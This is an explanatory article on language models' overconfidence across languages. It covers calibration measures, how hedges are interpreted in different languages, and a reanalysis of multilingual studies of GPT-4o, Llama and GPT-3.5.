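# Overconfidence of language models across languages and people's overreliance on their answers

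## How a language model shows how sure it is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in dozens of languages, and the wording of an answer often signals how certain the answer is. A model is overconfident when its wording signals more certainty than its accuracy warrants. People overrely on the model when they act on an answer whose chance of being right is too low to justify doing so.

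How sure a model sounds can change with the language of the conversation. Asked for the capital of Malawi, a model might answer in English "It is definitely Lilongwe" and in Japanese "おそらくリロングウェだと思う", roughly "I think it is probably Lilongwe". Both answers name the same city, but only the Japanese one hints that it might be worth looking up. The answers are invented, but the phrasings are real. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) lists each among the phrases that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024, produced most often at the level of certainty it expresses.

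Any harm from a model's expressions of certainty depends on whether they match its accuracy in each language and whether users take them into account when deciding how much to rely on an answer. If the wording matches accuracy, answers with "definitely" are right more often than answers with "probably". Phrases of certainty and doubt mean different things in different languages. For example, a Japanese speaker who takes "I think" as ordinary politeness may rely on the answer as readily as an English speaker does.

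### Three places to read confidence

A language model's confidence is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish three forms: the probabilities the model computes, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging.

**Token probability** comes from the way a model produces text. It outputs one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of these steps:

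$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a product of about 0.65 and a length-corrected score of about 0.87. Confidence is simpler to measure on multiple-choice questions, where Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, use the highest probability among the answer options.

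**Verbalized confidence** is the number or rating a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct ...". If the model outputs "Lilongwe" and "0.9", its verbalized confidence is 0.9. A rating such as "medium confidence" also counts once the researcher assigns it a value.

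**Epistemic markers** are phrases that signal how sure the speaker is, such as "I think" or "it is definitely". A model can use them in an ordinary answer without being asked for a number. Users can judge how sure the model is only from these markers and verbalized confidence, since a chat window doesn't show token probabilities.

### Why they can disagree about one answer

For the question about Malawi, a model could give the answer a token probability of 0.5, state a confidence of 90% and write "I think it's Lilongwe". There are several reasons to expect these three signals of confidence to disagree.

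One problem with token probability is that it applies to a string of words, whereas the user cares about the claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) illustrates this with "Paris" and "It's Paris". If a model gives each a probability of 0.45, it appears unsure of either answer, although it has given the city a total probability of 0.9. Nobody can list every paraphrase of a complex claim and add up the probabilities, so Lin and colleagues also consider showing the model its finished answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability of the token "True".

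Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang note that the same answer gets one score after the question alone and another after the prompt that asked for a guess and a probability. Any token confidence a researcher reports is therefore specific to the context they chose, even if the paper doesn't mention that context.

Verbalized confidence and markers have a different weakness because they are themselves generated text. The model learned to produce them from human writing, and people do not use such phrases only to report probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes speakers who strengthen a statement to persuade and hedge it to be polite, for instance towards a superior. People also say "50" when they mean 47 or have no exact value in mind. A model may learn these habits along with the words. *Navigating the Grey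 Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) raises the possibility that models imitate observed language use when they handle markers, and that the markers do not reflect the model's uncertainty.

None of the three can be called the model's real confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask researchers to state which one each evaluation tests, because good results on one do not carry over to another. This matters for comparisons between languages, since a model could have equally good token probabilities in English and Japanese and still word its Japanese answers quite differently.

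### Strengtheners, moderate markers, weakeners and plain answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives three wordings of the same answer. Asked for the capital of Mauritania, a model can reply "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", or just "It's Nouakchott". The first contains a strengthener, the second contains a weakener, also called a hedge, and the third is a plain answer with no epistemic marker. Rathi and colleagues add a middle category, the moderate marker.

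| Category | Certainty it signals | English examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | Absolute or nearly so | "It is definitely X", "It must be X", "I am confident that it is X" |
| Moderate marker | Between certainty and doubt | "It is most likely X", "I believe it is X", "It should be X" |
| Weakener | Doubt | "It might be X", "It could be X", "There is a possibility that it is X" |
| Plain answer | None stated | "The answer is X" |

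For each language, Rathi and colleagues had three annotators rate the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases on a scale from 1 to 7. A phrase counted as weak if most annotators rated it 1 or 2, moderate if most rated it 3 to 5, and strong if most rated it 6 or 7.

Some common phrases are hard to classify in this scheme. Rathi and colleagues list "I think" as a weak expression but "I believe it is X" as a moderate one. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto count both "I think" and "I believe" as weakeners, and mention that linguists disagree on whether such phrases are strictly hedges. The share of "weak" answers in any study therefore depends partly on how its raters or authors classified such phrases.

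A model can also express how sure it is without adverbs. A factive verb, such as "know" or "realize", presupposes that what follows is true. For example, "we realize it's Nouakchott" makes sense only if it is Nouakchott. An evidential marker names the source of the information, as in "Wikipedia says it's Nouakchott", and can strengthen or weaken the answer depending on the source.

### Calibration

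A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

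No finite test can check this for every value of $p$. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence instead, say 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

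where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the number of answers overall, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in the bin.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. It gives the other 100 at 60% confidence, and 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

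The formula takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so a high ECE in a language doesn't prove that the model is overconfident there. If the model had given the first hundred answers at 70% confidence and got 90 of them right, the ECE would still be 0.10, but the model would now be underconfident. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify that choice.

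### The Brier score and discrimination

The Brier score dispenses with bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ in answer $i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The 200 answers above score 0.245. If the model lowered its 90% to 70%, the share of those answers that were right, its calibration would be perfect on these answers, but the score would fall only to 0.225. The rest of the score remains because, as Lin and colleagues explain, the Brier score combines calibration error with sharpness, which is how far the confidence values move away from the middle towards 0 and 1.

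Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC for the 200 answers is only about 0.55 because so many right and wrong answers share the same confidence.

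A model can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose two models each get 70% of their answers right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence, so it is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model B gives 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one, so its confidence separates them perfectly, but it is overconfident overall.

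| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model B: 95% if right, 85% if wrong | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1 |

Models A and B have almost the same Brier score. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which three answers in ten to check. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who knew how its confidence relates to its errors could remove them all by discarding every answer given with 85% confidence. A single score is therefore a poor basis for ranking languages, because a model might behave like A in one language and like B in another.

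Markers such as "definitely" must be converted to numbers before any of these formulas apply. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) does this using decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to a statement based only on its wording. The value therefore depends on the reader, including the reader's language.

### Overconfidence and plain inaccuracy

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, so a change in either can make it more or less overconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives every answer 99% confidence is overconfident, while a less accurate model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is not.

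For worded answers, Rathi and colleagues use the overconfidence rate, the share of answers with a strengthener that are wrong. This rate depends on both the model's accuracy and its use of strengtheners. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and 60 of the same 100 in another language, attaching "definitely" or its equivalent to 50 answers chosen at random in each language. Its expected overconfidence rate is 20% in English and 40% in the other language, although it uses strengtheners equally often in both. Users of the other language do face more confident errors, because the model is less accurate there but doesn't adjust its wording. Reducing those errors would require better answers or fewer strengtheners.

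*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for wording that matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. One way to estimate that confidence is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers conflict. A model that gives the same wrong capital for a country every time and writes "definitely" is faithful in this sense, but it still misleads the user.

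### Resource level and instruction tuning

High-resource languages, such as English, German or Japanese, have a lot of text available for training, while low-resource languages, such as Swahili, have little. Developers often keep their training data secret, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues estimate a language's resource level from its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

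After a language model has learned from large amounts of raw text, instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests. Most of the training examples are usually in English, so the model gets far more practice phrasing answers in English than in any other language.

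## What words of certainty and doubt mean in different languages

People can easily confuse how often speakers of a language hedge with how much doubt its readers take from a hedge. A hedge is good evidence of doubt if speakers hedge a lot because they are often unsure, but weak evidence if they do it because plain statements sound rude.

### How a frequent hedge loses force

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to claim only what they have evidence for. Someone who says "I think it's Lilongwe" instead of "It's Lilongwe" therefore seems to lack the evidence for the plain claim. This inference is weaker if the listener knows of another reason to hedge, such as politeness.

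The rational speech act framework, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, puts this reasoning into probabilities. The listener considers how often a sure speaker and an unsure speaker would each choose the phrase, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{unsure} \mid \text{hedge}) = \frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{unsure})\,P(\text{unsure})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{unsure})\,P(\text{unsure}) + P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{sure})\,P(\text{sure})}$$

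In the full framework, speakers also choose words by predicting how a listener will understand them, but the formula alone shows how a hedge loses force.

In two hypothetical communities, A and B, people are sure of 70% of their statements and unsure of the rest. They are right 95% of the time when they are sure and 50% of the time when they are unsure. People in A rarely hedge when they are sure, while people in B usually do, out of politeness. People in a third community, C, have the same hedging habits as those in A but are unsure of 80% of their statements.

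| Community | Hedge when sure | Hedge when unsure | Share of all statements with a hedge | Chance that a hedged statement is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 31% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 76% | 79% |
| C | 10% | 80% | 66% | 51% |

In languages A and B, a statement has about an 82% chance of being right before the listener considers its wording. A hedge lowers that chance to 60% in A but only to 79% in B. A listener who checks everything with less than a 70% chance of being right should therefore look up a hedged statement in A but accept one in B.

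People in C hedge about twice as often as people in A, but their hedges are just as reliable a sign of doubt. In both A and C, an unsure speaker is eight times as likely to hedge as a sure one, compared with about 1.3 times in B. Frequent hedging therefore makes a hedge a less reliable sign of doubt only if people also hedge what they are sure of.

Rathi and colleagues suggest that listeners might discount weakeners in Japanese because weakeners are so common. Their reliance experiment with Japanese speakers fits this explanation. But the explanation needs evidence that Japanese speakers hedge often and that they hedge even statements they are sure of.

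### What linguists have found about hedging habits

Rathi and colleagues summarize the linguistic literature as showing that English and French speakers mostly use moderate markers, Japanese speakers use weakeners as a baseline, and German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners. They call these differences robust across speakers and domains, but the studies they cite vary widely in how well they support this.

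In *Semantics and Pragmatics of Hedges in English and Japanese*, Itani (1995) defines hedges as expressions of weak commitment to the information conveyed, from "probably" to Japanese particles such as "ne" and "kedo". Itani argues that hedging is pragmatic, because listeners can infer weak commitment from more than the coded meaning of the words. This helps explain why a dictionary is a poor guide to the strength of a hedge, but the theory does not compare how often people use hedges.

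Rathi and colleagues cite Shizuka Lauwereyns's 2000 dissertation, which compares younger and older speakers of Japanese. In *Hedges in Japanese conversation*, Lauwereyns (2002) counted how often 20 pairs of speakers used 26 hedges. Younger people hedged more than older people, and women more than men. The data did not support a third hypothesis about differences between casual and formal speech. Everyone in the study spoke Japanese, so it can't show that Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers. Some of the 26 expressions, such as "toka" ("or something") and "nanka" ("like"), may have little to do with doubt about a fact.

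In *Hedging praise in English and Japanese book reviews*, Itakura (2013) finds that reviewers hedged praise more often in Japanese than in English, and suggests that Japanese norms of politeness and a wish to remain non-committal may explain the difference. This is the best evidence here for a community like B, since a reviewer can be quite sure that a book is good and still hedge the compliment. However, praising a book is very different from answering a factual question, such as what the capital of Malawi is.

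The evidence that Rathi and colleagues cite for German and Mandarin comes largely from writing about science. Svenja Kranich's 2011 article compares English popular science texts, their German translations and texts originally written in German. Yingli Yang's 2013 article compares hedges in English and Chinese scientific discourse. Writers who hedge less often in one language don't necessarily use words like "definitely" more often, because they could instead write more plain statements, with neither kind of word.

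The other studies concern accounting standards, where a word like "probable" can determine whether a company must record an expected loss. Davidson and Chrisman examined translations of uncertainty expressions in Canadian standards in 1994, and Doupnik and Richter compared interpretations across countries in 2003. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, conclude from this research that both culture and translation errors can make readers interpret these expressions differently. Rathi and colleagues cite Doupnik and Richter for the claim that German speakers *use* more strengtheners, although that study examined how people *interpret* uncertainty expressions.

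### What numbers people attach to the phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines each of its uncertainty terms as a range of probabilities. "Very likely", for instance, means above 90%. The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so researchers can compare how readers of different languages understand a term that is meant to have the same meaning in all of them.

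Harris and colleagues gave the IPCC's terms to 110 first-year psychology students in London and 84 in China. The students saw each term without a sentence around it and gave the number from 0 to 100 that best matched it, supposing an expert had used it about a future event. The researchers then repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park in London and 105 people in a park in Jinan, in case the students were unusual. The Chinese participants gave much lower numbers for the high terms than the IPCC intends:

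| IPCC term | Chinese wording | Intended probability | Median, Chinese students | Median, people in the Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 几乎确定 | Above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | 很可能 | Above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | 可能 | Above 66% | 50% | 50% |

British participants also gave numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but usually to a lesser degree than Chinese participants. Excluding "about as likely as not", the British students' answers were on average 32 percentage points from 50%, compared with 20 for the Chinese students. In the parks, the averages were closer, at 24 and 19 points. The Londoners there placed "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" closer to 50% than the Chinese participants did. One Londoner said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

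The Chinese students also distinguished less between the terms. Only 6% of them gave all seven numbers in the order the IPCC intends, compared with 37% of the British students.

A far larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), found much the same pattern in all of its 25 samples and 17 languages. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), the study collected almost 11,000 valid responses from people who read eight sentences from IPCC reports. The sentences contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. One group had the IPCC's table of terms and ranges, and the other saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

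In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Including probability ranges in the sentence brought the estimates closer to the intended values and made them more similar across languages.

Some of this pull towards the middle would happen in any language. Nobody can overestimate a term that means "above 99%" by much, so most mistakes lower the average. But this can't explain a median of 50% for "likely", because readers had plenty of room to overestimate it.

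The two studies agree on the general pattern, but Harris and colleagues found that its size can differ a lot between two languages. They accept that a climate context and a table of ranges might have removed the difference, though they doubt it. A chatbot user has the context of a question and an answer but no table, so neither study quite matches chatbot use.

### Phrases that change strength in translation

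The gap between British and Chinese readers could come from culture or from the Chinese wording, and Harris and colleagues say their studies can't separate these causes. The IPCC's Chinese report mistranslated "unlikely" as 不可能 (bù kěnéng), which means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues used 不大可能 instead when they compared the two countries.

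The translation of "likely" is harder to judge. The Chinese report uses 可能 (kěnéng), which can also mean "possible". Its median probability was the same as that of the Chinese phrase for "about as likely as not". Harris and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lau and Ranyard in which Chinese participants used kěnéng for probabilities from 20% to 95%. If an English speaker reads "likely" as 70% and a Chinese speaker reads kěnéng as 50%, they may therefore still agree about the chances, because kěnéng may be a poor translation of "likely".

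The labels that Rathi and colleagues obtained for GPT-4o's phrases contain similar mismatches. Their Mandarin raters labelled "它可能是X" ("it is kěnéng X") as weak, whereas English raters labelled "it is likely X" as moderate. The other languages don't line up neatly either:

| Closest English phrase | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it is X" | Weak | "Je pense que c'est X": moderate | "Ich denke, dass es X ist": moderate | "X da to omou": weak |
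| "It is likely X" | Moderate | "C'est probablement X": moderate | "Es ist wahrscheinlich X": weak | "X de aru kanōsei ga takai": moderate |

By these labels, a translator who wants to keep the strength of "it is likely" in German would need to write "es ist *sehr* wahrscheinlich" ("it is very likely"), which the German raters put in the moderate category. The literal translation, "es ist wahrscheinlich", would turn a moderate answer into a weak one. Translating "I think" literally as "ich denke" would instead turn a weak answer into a moderate one.

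Individual labels may not be fully reliable. "Wahrscheinlich" is labeled weak (a rating of 1 or 2 out of 7), which is surprisingly low for a word that normally means more likely than not. The German raters may have understood the scale differently from the English raters. Rathi and colleagues also selected raters partly for how well they matched the researchers' own coding of 15 trial answers, so the labels aren't an unfiltered sample of native speakers' intuitions.

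Rathi and colleagues measured agreement among raters of the same language with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English, which they argue is high enough to compare languages. But raters of different languages may still use the scale differently. Three Germans could agree perfectly on a 2 where three English speakers would use a 3. Bilingual raters who judged phrases in both languages would be a better test of equivalence.

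Translations sometimes omit hedges. *Hedges and all that*, a study of English and Spanish, reports that a Spanish version lacked hedging devices present in the original. English relies mainly on modal expressions and softening adverbs, whereas Spanish has a wider range of verbs for the same purpose. A translator who looks for a Spanish adverb to match each English one could easily miss a more natural verb.

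### Differences among people who share a language

Speakers of the same language already disagree so much about these words that language may be the wrong thing to compare. In an example from the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, "likely" may mean at least a 50% chance to one person and at least 75% to another. Another review, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled the results of health studies and found an average of 84% for "very likely", with wide variation within and between studies.

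Ulmer and colleagues report that people also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Among equally common events, they read it as higher when the consequences are severe. "Possible" can therefore mean different probabilities when a doctor says it and when a weather forecaster does, even in the same language.

Even definitions based on ordinary usage match only a minority of readers' interpretations. Budescu describes an attempt to derive better ranges for the four IPCC terms from the way American participants used them in daily life. Among British and Australian participants, who also read the terms in English, about 40% of readings agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges.

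In the combined data from both studies by Harris and colleagues, country accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's average estimates that remained after allowing for gender, age and whether participants were students. This figure understates the gap for terms such as "likely", since the countries differed most at the high end of the scale. Still, knowing whether a reader is Chinese or British doesn't help much in predicting the number they have in mind.

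The objection is therefore right about individuals, but language still matters. Readers of the same language interpret a phrase differently, and a badly matched translation shifts their average interpretation, so that most of them trust the answer too much or too little. A developer can correct this shift by choosing a different phrase, but that won't remove the differences between readers. The results from 17 languages suggest that putting a number next to the phrase reduces both problems.

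### How language models interpret the phrases

Recent models interpret English phrases much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a probability for each of 11 English expressions. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of human readers. The models as a group ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and mostly gave slightly higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

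The comparison across languages comes from older models. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested 17 phrases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, and on ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, in Chinese. The two GPT models gave similar probabilities in both languages for most phrases, but the median for "highly likely" differed between languages by 10 percentage points in each model. For "we doubt", it differed by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. Translation may explain the gap for "we doubt", since the common Chinese verb 怀疑 (huáiyí) can mean either "doubt" or "suspect".

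ERNIE-4 differed from the GPT models on several phrases even when all answered in Chinese, so the training data may matter as well as the language of the prompt. It is hard to say which model was closer to how Chinese readers understand the phrases, because Tang and colleagues compared every model with the same survey of 123 people about English phrases. If Chinese readers understand the phrases differently, as Harris and colleagues found for the IPCC's terms, a model could match the survey and still be wrong about what they mean in Chinese.

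A model that interprets a phrase as people do may not use it that way in its own answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's marker "I think" had a mean probability of 0.71 on a set of science questions, while "I'm confident" had only 0.65. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* reports that in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average internal confidence behind different markers fell within a narrow range, and the confidence behind a given marker shifted from task to task.

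Most of those models seemed to keep their markers in a fairly stable order across tasks, but much of this stability came from plain answers. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders in different tasks was 0.88 with plain answers included and 0.27 without them.

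## How often confidently worded answers are wrong, language by language

A direct way to test a model's wording is to count how many of its confidently worded answers are wrong. Most such counts cover only English, but two studies have compared several languages. The earlier one seems to count plain answers as confident, while Rathi and colleagues count only answers with a strengthener.

### GPT-3.5 in six languages

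In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 the same 1,000 trivia questions in six languages. They translated the questions with Google Translate, and one native speaker per language corrected the translations and judged the answers. The native speakers sorted the answers into confident answers, answers that expressed uncertainty, and admissions of not knowing. An answer stated without hedging presumably counted as confident, since it fits neither of the other categories.

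| Language | Answers worded confidently | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 83% |
| German | 99% | 78% |
| Dutch | 99% | 74% |
| Spanish | 98% | 70% |
| Hindi | 100% | 13% |
| Amharic | 28% | 0.5% |

The Amharic answers were no more cautious than the others. The remaining 72% were simply unintelligible.

When a model words nearly every answer confidently, the share of confident answers that are wrong is roughly its error rate. That rate rose from 17% in English to 87% in Hindi, but the wording didn't become less confident. The Hindi answers were also mostly coherent, unlike the Amharic ones, so readers couldn't usually tell from garbled text that an answer was wrong.

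Token probabilities didn't separate right answers from wrong ones in Hindi either. A score that Krause and colleagues computed from them averaged 0.88 for both, compared with 0.88 for right answers and 0.82 for wrong ones in English. The model answered about 19% of the Hindi questions in English, and 44% of those answers were right. This suggests that it had some of the knowledge but often failed to produce it in Hindi.

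Each language had only one annotator, so nobody could check the labels against a second opinion. The study also used an outdated model version, which OpenAI scheduled for retirement in January 2024. It is still useful as an extreme case in which accuracy drops sharply but the wording stays the same.

### How Rathi and colleagues elicited certainty

Models rarely produce epistemic markers unprompted, so Rathi and colleagues asked for them. They took their questions from MMLU, an English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For Japanese, they used an existing hand-checked machine translation of part of the test. They then translated the same questions into French, German and Mandarin with Google Translate, giving 7,494 parallel questions in five languages.

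Each prompt began with ten solved examples to show the model the format. Each example had a question, four options, the letter of an answer and a comment such as "I have no doubt that it is C". In each prompt, half the examples expressed certainty and half uncertainty. To find natural phrases, the researchers asked ten crowdworkers per language to write five expressions of certainty and five of uncertainty, and used the ten most frequent.

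The examples did not teach the model when to express certainty. In the English prompt, "I don't know if it's C" follows a correct answer about the sizes of infinite sets, while "It's definitely D" follows an answer about smoking and breastfeeding. A model could copy this format by choosing confidence markers at random. The comment also came after the answer letter, so the model had already answered when it produced the marker.

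Rathi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. Llama 3.1 officially supports French and German but not Japanese or Mandarin. Each model gave 22,482 responses per language across three versions of the prompt.

The human annotators labelled only GPT-4o's phrases because labelling Llama's as well would have cost too much. For Llama, the researchers trained three classifiers per language, each to predict one annotator's labels, and took the majority vote. On GPT-4o phrases held back from training, the classifiers chose the right category 78% of the time on average, compared with about 84% for a human annotator. They may do worse on Llama's phrases because they were trained only on GPT-4o's.

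### The overconfidence rates

GPT-4o's answers with a strengthener were wrong least often in English and most often in Mandarin. The table also includes the overall error rate on the test, calculated from the accuracy that Rathi and colleagues report.

| GPT-4o | Wrong overall | Wrong when it used a strengthener | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 11.3% | 0.59 |
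| French | 23.7% | 16.0% | 0.67 |
| German | 22.2% | 15.4% | 0.70 |
| Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% | 0.65 |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | about 18% | 0.74 |

These error rates are high for phrases that express near certainty. Someone who believed every answer that said "it is definitely" would be wrong about one time in nine in English and more than one time in six in Mandarin.

The Llama models did far worse:

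| Language | Llama 70B: wrong overall | Llama 70B: wrong with strengthener | Llama 8B: wrong overall | Llama 8B: wrong with strengthener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.3% | 35.6% | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| French | 42.5% | 42.8% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| German | 65.5% | 66.4% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Japanese | 54.1% | 53.1% | 68.7% | 69.6% |

Rathi and colleagues also report averages across languages of 39% for the larger Llama and 49% for the smaller one. These are well below the unweighted means of these four languages, which are about 50% and 62%. The reported averages presumably give more weight to languages with more strengtheners.

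### How much of the gap is lower accuracy

All three models were less accurate outside English, which by itself would raise their overconfidence rates there. Comparing the overconfidence rate with the overall error rate helps to separate this effect from the choice of wording. If a model used strengtheners at random, the answers containing them would be wrong as often as its answers overall. The further the overconfidence rate falls below the overall error rate, the better a word like "definitely" indicates that an answer is correct.

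Llama's confident wording is almost no guide to whether its answers are right. The two rates are never more than three percentage points apart, and in German they are 65.5% and 66.4% for the larger model. Rathi and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in Llama's accuracy between strengtheners, moderate markers and weakeners. The large gap between English and German therefore arises because more of Llama's answers are right in English.

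GPT-4o's answers are wrong less often when they contain strengtheners, but the ratios in the last column of its table suggest that this reduction is proportionally smaller outside English. If it had been the same in Mandarin as in English, the Mandarin overconfidence rate would have been about 14.3%. Lower accuracy would then explain roughly 3 of the 7 points between the two languages, and less informative wording would explain the rest. By the same calculation, accuracy would explain 44% of the gap between English and German, 58% for French and 64% for Japanese.

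Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them makes accuracy look more important. GPT-4o's error rate for answers with a strengthener was lower than its overall error rate by 7.8 points in English, 7.7 in French and 8.1 in Japanese. On this measure the wording was about equally informative in all three languages, so lower accuracy explains nearly all of the gap. It explains about three quarters of the gap for German and Mandarin.

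There is no strong reason to prefer either calculation. If these figures can be compared at all, lower accuracy accounts for roughly half of GPT-4o's gap or more, and the claim that its wording is less informative outside English is secure only for German and Mandarin.

Some of the lower accuracy may come from the test rather than the model. The smaller Llama got 23% of the German questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It did better in Japanese and Mandarin, which it does not officially support. A flaw in the German translation or in how the researchers read the answers could explain this result better than the model being weak in German.

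Faults in a test can make a model look much worse in one language than in another. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6% in English and 82.4% in French on a multilingual test. After corrections to the test data and to the rule for extracting answers, the scores were 99.6% and 98.8%, so a gap of 15 points shrank to less than one. GPT-4o's accuracy on the MMLU questions differed between English and the other languages by only 3 to 5 points, and nobody had checked the French, German and Mandarin translations by hand, so translation errors could account for some of that difference. A mistranslated question can also make a model look overconfident, because a correct answer to the translated question may be marked wrong against the answer key for the original.

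### The answers that dropped out

The two error rates for GPT-4o rest on different sets of responses. The overall rate describes performance on the test as a whole, while the overconfidence rate covers only responses in which the model followed the format and used a strengthener. GPT-4o often failed to produce a usable marker, and how often it failed varied greatly with the language:

| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
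|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 99% | 100% |
| French | 89% | 69% | 57% |
| German | 55% | 99% | 100% |
| Japanese | 77% | 99% | 100% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 66% | 1% |

*Share of responses with a usable marker*

Rathi and colleagues removed the failed responses from their results. About 42% of GPT-4o's remaining English answers had a strengthener, so its English overconfidence rate is based on only about 12% of its English responses. The questions were parallel across languages, but the answers counted in each language came from different subsets of them. If GPT-4o tended to add a comment to easier questions in English, its English overconfidence rate would be misleadingly low.

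As a rough calculation, suppose that GPT-4o's strengtheners carried no information in English, so that all answers with a marker were wrong 11.3% of the time. If the overall error rate of 19% covers all responses, answers without a marker would have to be wrong about 22% of the time, which is quite possible. The required rate would be about 26% in Mandarin, 30% in German, 50% in Japanese and 85% in French.

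GPT-4o gets three quarters of the French questions right, so an 85% error rate is hard to believe. Its strengtheners therefore almost certainly carry information in French, and probably do in Japanese. The comparison with the overall error rate is much weaker evidence that they do in English, where they had seemed most informative.

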